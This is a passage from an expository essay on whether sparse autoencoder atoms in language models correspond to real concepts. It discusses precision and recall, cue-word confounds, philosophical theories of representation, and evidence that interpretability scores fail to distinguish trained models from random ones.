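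A narrow atom can easily have high precision but low recall, which is the share of all fitting cases on which it fires. An atom that fired only on the Lord's Prayer would have perfect precision for religion, but its recall would be close to zero. An atom that also fired on most descriptions of Ramadan, Passover and Hindu weddings would have far higher recall.

Sparse training can itself lower recall. Suppose that religion has a direction r in activation space, that whatever is specific to Islam has a direction s at right angles to r, and that both have length 1. A passage about Ramadan then has the activation r + s. If the dictionary has one atom for each direction, both fire at strength 1 and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single atom pointing halfway between r and s would instead reconstruct the passage perfectly at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training favours the lower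 penalty, so the "religion" atom does not fire on Islamic texts.

In absorption, a more specific atom takes over some of a general atom's cases. Grandien and colleagues looked for it in dictionaries trained on images, where an atom for tennis should be active whenever an atom for tennis rackets is. They found that absorption systematically damaged such hierarchies. Sometimes the general atom did not activate at all, and sometimes its activation only weakened as the specific atom's strengthened.

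Low recall in one atom is therefore poor evidence that the model has no concept of religion. A researcher could count a passage as detected whenever any of the atoms for religion, Islam or Buddhism fires. If this group of atoms has high recall, it is a better candidate for the concept than the atom labelled "religion", which responds to something more like "religion other than Islam".

### Wording and company

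Most religious passages contain religious words, so an ordinary sample of text barely tests whether an atom responds to the topic or to the words. Rewording experiments keep a passage's meaning and change its vocabulary. For example, "The congregation prayed for the sick" might become "They knelt together and asked their maker to make the ill well again". An atom passes if it fires with similar strength on both sentences and fails if it fires only on the first.

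An atom can meet this criterion and still depend on words, because words are a language model's only input. "Knelt" and "maker", for example, are also evidence of religion. But the atom must not depend on a short list of words that another writer could easily avoid. Atoms can therefore meet the criterion to different degrees.

The fourth criterion reverses the test by using text that contains the topic's vocabulary but is about something else. An atom passes if, for example, it does not fire on a notice that the church hall is free for yoga. Each firing on such a notice lowers precision, but these notices are rare in ordinary text, so an atom can fire on most of them and still have high precision.

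### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 passages through a model, and people judge that 500 of them are about religion. An atom labelled "religion" fires on 400 passages, of which 360 are religious. Its precision is 360/400, or 90%, and its recall is 360/500, or 72%. The researcher then makes a list of cue words such as "church", "prayer" and "holy", and sorts the passages by whether they contain any of them. The invented results are:

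| Passages | Number | Atom fires on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, with cue words | 380 | 350 | 92% |
| Religious, without cue words | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| Not religious, with cue words | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Not religious, without cue words | 9,440 | 0 | 0% |

The atom fires on nearly all the religious passages that contain cue words but almost none of the religious passages that lack them. It also fires on two-thirds of the passages that contain cue words but aren't about religion. The label "church vocabulary" would fit it better on both precision (390/400, or 97.5%) and recall (390/440, or 89%).

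A cue-word detector and a religion detector would behave differently on only 180 of the 10,000 passages. Of these, 120 are religious but contain no cue words, and 60 contain cue words but are not religious. The atom behaves as a cue-word detector would on 150 of the 180, since it doesn't fire on 110 of the religious passages and does fire on 40 of the non-religious ones. It behaves as a religion detector would on the other 30. The remaining 9,820 passages, which include 350 of the atom's 400 firings, can't be used to tell which kind of detector it is.

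Among passages with cue words, the atom fires on 92% of the religious ones and 67% of the rest. The atom may respond partly to their religious subject, or the religious passages may contain more cue words each. The researcher could find out by comparing passages that have the same number of cue words.

### Hard cases

A Buddhist text may advise the reader to watch each craving arise and let it pass, without using any word from a list of religious terms compiled with churches in mind. An atom for religion should fire on this text. But a reader who didn't know the source might take the advice for a guide to stress relief, so failing to fire here is weaker evidence against the atom than failing to fire on a plain description of Ramadan.

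"Holy cow, what a goal!" contains a religious cue word but isn't about religion. In a dictionary of token activations, it matters where in the sentence the religion atom fires. A model that reads from left to right computes the vector for "holy" before it reaches "cow", so it is reasonable for the atom to fire on "holy", which often begins a religious phrase. If the atom still fires at "goal", it has failed as a concept of religion.

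An atheist tract is about religion, so an atom that represents the subject should fire on it. If it doesn't, that would suggest the atom tracks devotion, or the way devout people write. The tract can't show whether an atom responds to the subject or to its cue words, because it is full of both.

A report on the loan business of a bank called Trinity should activate a "finance" atom but not a "religion" atom. The "religion" atom could acceptably fire briefly on the name, for the same reason as with "holy", if it stopped when the text moved on to interest rates.

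### French, finance and religion

The figures in the table would mean something different for an atom labelled "French". French words and grammar make a passage French, so no French passage lacks them, and the table's second row would be empty. The atom should stop firing when a passage is translated into English, even though the meaning is preserved. It should fire on both a recipe and a physics paper if they are in French. Features such as Paris, cheese and the French parliament merely accompany the language. An atom that fired on an English article about Paris would be tracking the country or its culture.

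Finance is an intermediate case, because terms such as "bond yield" and "hedge fund" are part of the practice itself. Someone explaining a bond without jargon would still have to mention lending, repayment and interest. A "finance" atom can therefore depend heavily on financial vocabulary and still deserve its label. But it should distinguish the yield of a bond from the yield of a wheat field, and it should fire on a plain statement that a company is borrowing money from the public and will pay it back in ten years.

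Religious words are much easier to separate from their subject. Different traditions have different vocabularies, and people can describe a fast or a funeral in everyday language. Religious words also appear in curses, surnames and the names of banks, where the subject isn't religion. Rewording is therefore a fair and demanding test for a "religion" atom. It is the wrong test for a "French" atom unless the new wording is also in French.

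### Use by the model

An atom could meet all four criteria so far and still play no part in what the model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone using the map to find their way responds only to the information about the streets, so for them the map represents the streets and not the ink.

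Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into tests for language models. Her three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property are:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

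For the first criterion, Harding asks whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors, can predict the property on new inputs. Success shows that there is mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The entropy H(Z) measures our uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. In the worked example, the uncertainty about whether a passage is religious is about 0.29 bits. Knowing whether the atom fires reduces it to about 0.12 bits, a 57% reduction. The same calculation for cue words gives 80%. The atom carries substantial information about both, so we can't use the first criterion to choose between them.

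Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. The researcher reduces that information, leaves information about other properties roughly unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding illustrates the last condition with a model that has to continue "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, it may be doing worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

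A "religion" atom would pass if removing it made the model less likely to continue a story about the last evening of Ramadan with the breaking of the fast, without affecting the model's grammar. It would fail if removing it changed nothing, or if the model began to write ungrammatical sentences on every subject.

Success on one task may not be enough to make an atom a concept. Harding's criteria concern a particular task, and Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks. A map of Toronto can be used to get between any two points in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre. By this standard, a "religion" atom should help to explain what the model does when it summarises a sermon, answers a question about Ramadan and sorts news articles by subject.

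Dictionaries of document embeddings need a different version of the test. The embedding model has no further role after it produces the vector, so the relevant use is in the system that takes the vector as input, such as a search engine that ranks documents by similarity.

### The possibility of being wrong

If we call it an error when an atom fires on the yoga notice, we are assuming that the atom means "religion". If it means "religion or cue words", firing on the notice is not an error.

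The philosopher Fred Dretske based his account of representation on a relation he called indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that an event indicates a state of affairs only if that state obtains and has a probability of 1 given the event and suitable background conditions. Smoke, for example, indicates fire only if there is a fire, so indication can never be false.

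By this strict standard, the atom in the worked example doesn't indicate religion, because only 90% of its firings are on passages about religion. It also narrowly fails to indicate cue words, which appear in the passages for 97.5% of its firings. But all 400 firings are on passages that are about religion or contain cue words, so within the sample the atom meets the standard for "religion or cue words". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that other notions of carrying information may be less strict. One of these, mutual information, allows exceptions but doesn't by itself justify calling them errors.

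Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in somebody's brain means "dog" because dogs cause it, but a fox in bad light can cause it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* asks why we should say the state means "dog" and is false of the fox, when it could mean "dog or fox" and be true. If a state means whatever causes it, anything that would have counted as a mistake becomes part of its meaning.

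Dretske answered that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. A state can have that function and fail to perform it, so a representation can be wrong. Functions can also narrow down what a state is about. The mercury in a thermometer responds to atmospheric pressure as well as temperature, but it measures temperature because that is its function.

It's hard to say where an atom would get a function like this. SAE training rewards the atom for helping to rebuild activations with few active atoms, whatever the activations are about. The language model's own training is a better candidate, since it may have kept a direction for religion that helped to predict the next word. But "parish" and "vicar" are more likely than usual even in a notice about yoga in a church hall. A cue-word detector therefore also helps with prediction, and training gives no clear reason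 to prefer "religion" to "religion or cue words". Fodor made a similar objection to Dretske's suggestion that states acquire their functions during a period of learning. A fox that appeared during that period would have set off the "dog" state, so one could equally say that the learner had learned "dog or fox".

Fodor proposed that mistakes depend on correct cases. Foxes set off the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would too, but dogs could still set it off if foxes didn't. For the atom in the table, the dependence seems to run in the wrong direction. It mostly ignores religious passages without cue words, so it appears to respond to religion because it responds to those words.

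Fodor's proposal has a well-known difficulty. A dog can affect the brain only through things such as its image on the retina or its bark, so the "dog" state might mean "image of a dog" instead. Likewise, a language model has access to religion only through words, so a "religion" atom might mean those words. In the case of dogs, no single image or sound is necessary, because many others would produce the same state. This suggests a practical guide for atoms, though not a full theory of meaning. The more unrelated wordings activate an atom, the less plausible it is that the atom means any one group of words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the general problem.

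Harding offers an experiment that avoids some of it. In her example, BERT, an older language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. To test the hypothesis that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping the probes' results for other properties the same. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

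The same experiment could settle how to interpret the atom's firing on the yoga notice. It would involve switching the atom off and measuring how well the model predicts the rest of the notice. If the model gives less probability to "prayer" and more to "mats", and its predictions improve, then the firing was a mistake about the subject. If its predictions get worse because it now gives too little probability to "parish" and "vicar", the firing was helping, and the atom's role was to register church vocabulary.

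The experiment works only if the researcher can change one property and keep the other. Harding accepts that this may be impossible when the two properties occur together in the training data, and that it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. A partial remedy she mentions is to use inputs that have one property without the other. In the worked example, those are the 180 passages where the words don't match the subject.

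Yetman does not make the possibility of error a condition for representation, because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Someone who follows a good map the wrong way round gets lost as reliably as someone who follows it correctly arrives, and a map with only the highways right is adequate for a driver who stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for a model to have beliefs, also treats this condition as redundant. It is still worth keeping for labels, because "religion" and "religion or cue words" differ in whether firing on the yoga notice counts as a mistake.

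An atom might meet every condition for representing religion and still not be a concept in a richer sense. Yetman leaves open whether a language model's representations are concepts, and many philosophers would also expect a concept to combine with others in reasoning.

### Whether the criteria ask too much

Someone who only wants to find religious texts in an archive may not care whether an atom counts as a concept. An atom with 90% precision and 72% recall is a decent filter, whatever it responds to. Similarly, an atom that responds to the clipped format of earnings reports would still find earnings reports.

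The same atom can become a worse filter when the archive changes. Suppose a new collection contains 600 non-religious passages with cue words instead of 60, perhaps because it includes a local newspaper that lists events in church halls. If the atom fires at the same rate in each row of the table, it will fire on 400 of them, and its precision will fall from 90% to 47%. If half of the religious passages lack cue words, its recall will fall from 72% to about 50%. An atom that followed the subject would have been a much more reliable filter.

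Another complaint is that the criteria demand sharper borders than human concepts have. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, ball games and card games share no single feature that makes them all games. They have overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Religion is probably the same. Some religions have no god, others have no clergy, and people disagree about whether Confucianism is a religion. No atom can match everyone's judgement on cases where people disagree, and a weak firing on a borderline text may be the right response. Overlapping groups of cues, none of them essential, may even be a large part of what a concept is.

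This is a good reason to treat the criteria as matters of degree, but it is a weak defense of the atom in the worked example, which fails on clear cases. Fasting during Ramadan is central to a major religion, and yoga in a church hall is clearly not a case of Christianity.

### Models without nameable parts

The criteria also assume that a model has separate parts that could correspond to concepts. Much work on dictionaries leans towards what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the view that everything a model represents has its own direction in activation space and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. Considerable evidence supports the weaker claim that models represent many properties this way, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything this way.

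Some parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the text. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a language model had something similar, an atom for it could be essential to the model's computation even if a list of the passages that activate it looked like nonsense.

Knowledge can also be spread through a system, with no single part expressing it. Daniel Dennett described a chess program designer who complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful and accurate for predicting the program's moves, but the program contained no such rule. The tendency emerged from many other rules working together. A language model's competence with religion could also emerge from many parts working together, so the lack of a "religion" atom would not show that the model lacked the concept.

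Conversely, a dictionary may contain atoms we can name even though the model computes with something else. Imagine a model that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into about fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever the quantities specify. An SAE trained on the activations in between might well learn a "giraffe" atom, because giraffes are a recurring combination of these quantities. The atom could have excellent precision and recall, and still fire however the request was worded. But the later layers use only the individual quantities, so the right values would make them draw a unicorn even if nobody had ever requested one.

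A simple test of use might not reveal that this atom isn't a concept. Removing it would change size, furriness and tail length at once, making the drawing look less like a giraffe, as the label predicts. The researcher would have to vary these quantities separately to discover that the model uses them to draw and doesn't need "giraffe" as a unit.

Unlike this imaginary model, language models deal with an enormous number of subjects, only a few of which come up in any passage. It therefore makes sense for them to represent subjects sparsely, even if they handle the details of each one through quantities that are active together. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against expecting a single answer, because a network may contain several kinds of representation with different structures. A model could have a true "religion" direction and still represent giraffes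 only as a set of measurements.

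## Why looking interpretable proves little

The usual argument for an atom's label is that the atom stands for a theme because the passages on which it fires most strongly share that theme, and a label naming the theme predicts fairly well where else the atom fires.

If an atom's twenty strongest examples are all sermons and the label "religion" scores highly, that is still weak evidence that the atom is a concept, because the same kind of evidence appears where there is no concept to find. The strongest examples for a random direction usually share a theme too, and language models can label the atoms of an untrained network about as well as those of a trained one.

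### Themes in random directions

An early warning came from research on single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through Google's BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. BERT's final layer represented each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences in a collection with the highest values.

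On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what songs meant, including songs by Eric Clapton and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one collection would have found a convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection.

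Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and marked any property that at least three of the ten shared. They did not know whether a set came from the top of a neuron's list, the top of a random direction's list, or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
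| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The last row shows that people see patterns in arbitrary sentences, but not often enough to explain the other two rows. The random directions are more troubling, because their top sentences shared a theme as often as the neurons' did, even though each direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons and there is no reason to think that BERT uses it for anything. Across the four collections, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average.

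Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mostly by the geometry of the vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together. They therefore have something in common, even if the direction itself means nothing. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences farthest along the same direction lie in a different place for each collection.

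A few outlying sentences made the illusion stronger. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

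### Why weak firings matter

A direction can be related to a concept in several ways that a top-ten list does not distinguish. Bolukbasi and colleagues separate three:

- **Global concepts:** moving along the direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept, from any starting point.
- **Dataset-level concepts:** this works only within the region that one collection occupies.
- **Local concepts:** sentences with the concept form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

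An unqualified label such as "religion" fits a direction only if the concept is global, so that moving along the direction makes religious sentences more common among questions, encyclopedia articles and novels alike. But ten religious sentences could also appear at the far end of a direction in two other cases. If religion is a dataset-level concept, the direction might work among encyclopedia articles and mean something else in novels. If religion is only a local concept, the religious cluster might merely happen to lie at that end.

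To tell whether a direction is global, one has to look beyond the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often particular tokens appeared in each group. Along a global direction, the count should rise or fall steadily through all five groups. Five counts in random order would do so in only 2 of 120 cases, or 1.7%. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT seems to have some global directions, but most of the trends in any one collection did not appear in all the others.

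Many of the tokens whose frequency changed steadily along the most neurons were common words such as "can" and "is", but "god" was also among them, with 76 neurons. A trend in religious vocabulary is therefore too common in BERT to show that any particular neuron detects religion.

The 20 passages on which an atom in a sparse dictionary fires most strongly can be a tiny share of the evidence about it. Suppose an atom fires on 5,000 passages, with a strength of about 10 on the top 20 and about 1 on the rest. The top 20 are 0.4% of the passages, and the weak firings together contribute roughly 25 times as much to the reconstructions (4,980 against 200). Examining only the top 20 therefore leaves out most of what the atom does in the dictionary.

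A list of top examples can also hide a real concept. If a direction blends ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one for each, and an annotator would see no pattern.

Atoms may be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons. An atom is inactive on most inputs, and unlike a random direction, it has been trained to help reconstruct many activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test atoms, and they studied one vector per sentence, so their results apply most directly to dictionaries of document embeddings. But their remedy takes little effort and works for any dictionary. It is to label an atom using one collection, then check whether the label still fits in a very different one.

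In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) conclude that the word that most activates a neuron is a poor guide to what the neuron encodes. They used an optimisation procedure to construct inputs that would activate 924 of BERT's neurons as strongly as possible. The average activation was 42.5, while the best single word for each neuron reached only 1.3, or about 3% of that. However, the constructed inputs barely resembled words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, which is less than that between "sofa" and "unit". BERT never receives such inputs when it reads text, so they may reveal little about what a neuron does with language.

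### How a label gets its score

The second step of the argument, that the label predicts the firings, seems to offer a remedy for all this. A label based on a coincidence among ten sentences should fail on new ones. Researchers mostly test this with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict an atom's firings when it knows only the label. There are three common versions:

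- **Simulation:** the judge reads a passage and estimates the atom's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual strengths.
- **Detection:** the judge reads several passages and picks out those in which the atom fires.
- **Fuzzing:** the judge reads passages with certain tokens marked. In some passages, these are the tokens on which the atom fired, and in others they are not. The judge has to say which passages have the correct marks.

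Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, and Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing a year later as alternatives that need less compute. The choice of method matters for topic detectors. An atom that fires on every word of a religious passage, including "the" and "of", could do well at detection but would probably do worse at fuzzing, because a judge with the label "religion" would expect marks on words like "church". An atom that responds only to church words would do well at both.

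Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for an atom after reading up to 15 of the passages on which the atom fired most strongly. The model then judged whether the label fit each of 100 passages. The atom had fired at various strengths on 50 of them, and the other 50 were random passages where it had not fired. The score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give about 0.5.

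Including firings of various strengths improves the test, but it can still give a high score to the wrong label. The invented "religion" atom from the worked example fires on 400 of 10,000 passages, 360 of them religious. With the label "religion", a perfect judge would be right about 90% of these passages. Of the 9,600 passages where the atom doesn't fire, only 140 are religious, so the judge would be right about 98.5% of them. The atom's overall score would be about 0.94.

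This atom misses 110 of the 120 religious passages without cue words. The test barely penalizes these misses because a random sample of 50 silent passages contains, on average, fewer than one religious passage that the atom missed. The label "church vocabulary" would score higher, at 0.985, but nobody would think to try it after seeing 0.94 for "religion". The pipeline reports the score of whatever label it produced.

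### What a stricter test found

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked how much a high simulation score guarantees. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Only around 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of these.

The researchers tested each label for two kinds of error. To find cases that the neuron missed, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each in a sentence. To find firings that the label did not cover, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

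On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (recall), and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fit the labels (precision). Huang and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, activated on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

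Simulation had missed these errors because Bills and colleagues' score used only ten passages, five from the top of the neuron's list and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", so the label is wrong about one of the two years. The score would reveal this only if at least one of the five random passages contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, and the label could get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

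Huang and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which averaged 0.56. F1 correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these neurons a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label. These neurons all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, though, and the scores may still be informative over their whole range. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero, while the original labels were supposed to describe strong activations. Still, a user who relied on such a label to find every mention of a subject, or to report only that subject, would make many mistakes.

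Huang and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from a group of neurons whether a phrase fit a label. F1 was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the one being tested, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. The corresponding scores for single neurons had been 0.60 and 0.29, so nearly all of the advantage of choosing neurons by their labels disappeared when the probe used 16 neurons. They also swapped neurons' values between inputs, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts through to the model's output.

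These results are all for neurons, and atoms usually get better labels. But the scoring has the same weakness for atoms, because any test that draws its negative cases at random will contain few of the rare passages on which the label and the atom disagree.

An interpretability score can be stable without measuring the right thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When Chanin scored the same dictionary five times with different random choices, the interpretability score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. He checked other tests by building artificial activations from known features and comparing the scores with the truth, but he could not check the interpretability score this way because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe. He also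 compared four similar dictionary designs and could distinguish them with confidence on only seven of 34 measures, which did not include the interpretability score.

### Labels for an untrained network

If a high score were good evidence that an atom captures something the model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should get low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the ordinary models and on several damaged versions:

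- models in their initial state, before any training
- models in which they had replaced every parameter with random noise of the same average size and spread
- models with random parameters everywhere except in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back
- a control, in which the model was intact but each token got a fresh random vector every time it appeared, so that even the same word never looked the same twice

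Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 atoms from each dictionary and judged them by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models. The interpretability score also changed little for dictionaries that were plainly bad in other ways. A tiny dictionary, with twice as many atoms as the activation has numbers and only four active at a time, rebuilt activations much less accurately than the normal one but scored about the same.

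One atom from a fully randomised model fires on the token "Christian". In two of its top three passages, the token is part of the name Hans Christian Andersen, and in the third it describes the leaders of a church. The atom's label mentions proper nouns and nouns related to "religion or technology". With one more church passage and a slightly less cautious label, the atom might have been labelled "religion", even though the network could not have learned anything about religion.

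Atoms like this can exist because the text has structure before any network processes it. In the randomised models, every token still has its own vector, even if the vector is arbitrary, and the random layers do not erase it. Heap and colleagues show how this works for a single layer. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, then multiplying it by any matrix of weights W gives:

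Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed but the strengths have not, so the result is still a sparse sum whose parts a dictionary can find. Real layers also apply functions like ReLU, which this equation omits. In small experiments with artificial data, random networks that included ReLU seemed to preserve sparsity and sometimes increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

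### Token entropy

The randomised models did differ from the trained ones in how many different tokens their atoms responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. They took the passages that activated an atom most strongly, calculated each distinct token's share of its total activation, and computed the entropy of these shares. An atom that fires only on "Christian" has an entropy of 0 bits. An atom whose activation is spread evenly over 8 tokens has 3 bits, and over 32 tokens, 5 bits.

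Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed lower in randomised ones. In the randomised models, atoms with higher entropy tended to have worse scores, so the well-labelled atoms were mostly those that fired on one or a few tokens. Trained models had some atoms with both high entropy and a good score. These are the interesting ones, because their labels have to describe what many different tokens have in common.

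Other researchers blamed this on the scoring rather than the dictionaries. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant noted that a single-token atom is the easiest kind to score well, since the judge only needs to look for the token. The participant also cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The experiment produced atoms for tokens such as "file" and "nature", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code, for which the researchers found no sensible interpretation.

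Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim that the average score cannot show that dictionaries of trained models find anything beyond what a random network contains, not that the dictionaries find nothing more. The reply defends SAEs but weakens the argument from scores, since it concedes that the score is highest for atoms that track a single word.

Token entropy identifies the crudest cue-word detectors, but an atom that fires equally on "church", "prayer", "holy" and 29 other religious words would have an entropy of 5 bits and probably an excellent score for the label "religion". It could still miss a description of Ramadan that used none of those words. A low-entropy atom could also detect a topic well, because a model might represent the topic of a sentence at the full stop. An atom that fired only on full stops after sentences about religion would have an entropy of 0 bits and could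 be a much better detector of the topic.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and put the randomness in the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in the ordinary way, and also in three restricted ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** each atom's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
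- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide what activates each atom stay random, and training can adjust only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

On interpretability, they report 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained dictionaries. They also tried two tests that don't involve labels. Sparse probing measures how well the single best atom predicts a property such as the language of a text. Causal editing changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. The table gives the results for one design, BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B:

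| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match full training holds only if one takes the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close to full training on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing, but neither comes close on both. Across all models and designs, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better than a frozen one in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Full training does help, but much less than one would expect if the tests measured the discovery of concepts.

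The result shows that the 0.87 score contains almost no information about an atom's direction. A label describes when an atom fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn even when the decoder was frozen or soft-frozen. An atom could therefore come to fire on religious passages while contributing a meaningless direction. Its label and high score would both be accurate, but someone who added that direction to a model's activations might not get text about religion.

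The frozen encoder is the better test of labels because its firings are mostly random, and its atoms scored clearly lower. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7, though even that is surprisingly many. The BERT results suggest a reason. An atom with random encoder weights and a high threshold fires only at the far end of a random direction, where neighbouring texts often share a theme.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

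The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Suppose an atom's starting direction is r, and training would like it to point along t, which is at right angles to r. Both have length 1. The closest it can get is:

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

The cosine similarity between d and t is 0.6. Its square is 0.36, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length can come from training. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An atom that starts with no relation to religion can therefore become strongly aligned with it.

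Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 atoms points exactly along a given direction, but an atom can be useful without doing so. Their further experiments answer the objection better. When they raised the minimum similarity between each atom and its random starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the share open to learning fell from 36% to about 10%. Explained variance dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Good reconstruction also evidently requires little movement, since they found that most directions in an ordinary dictionary were still close to their random starting values after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86.

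### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms and the correct number of active atoms, and counted how many true directions had a close match in each SAE's dictionary.

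In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 71%, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%.

These figures make the result look worse than it is, because almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. A dictionary that captured only these features would cover most of the occurrences in the data. But it would miss nearly every rare feature, and many specific concepts in a language model are rare.

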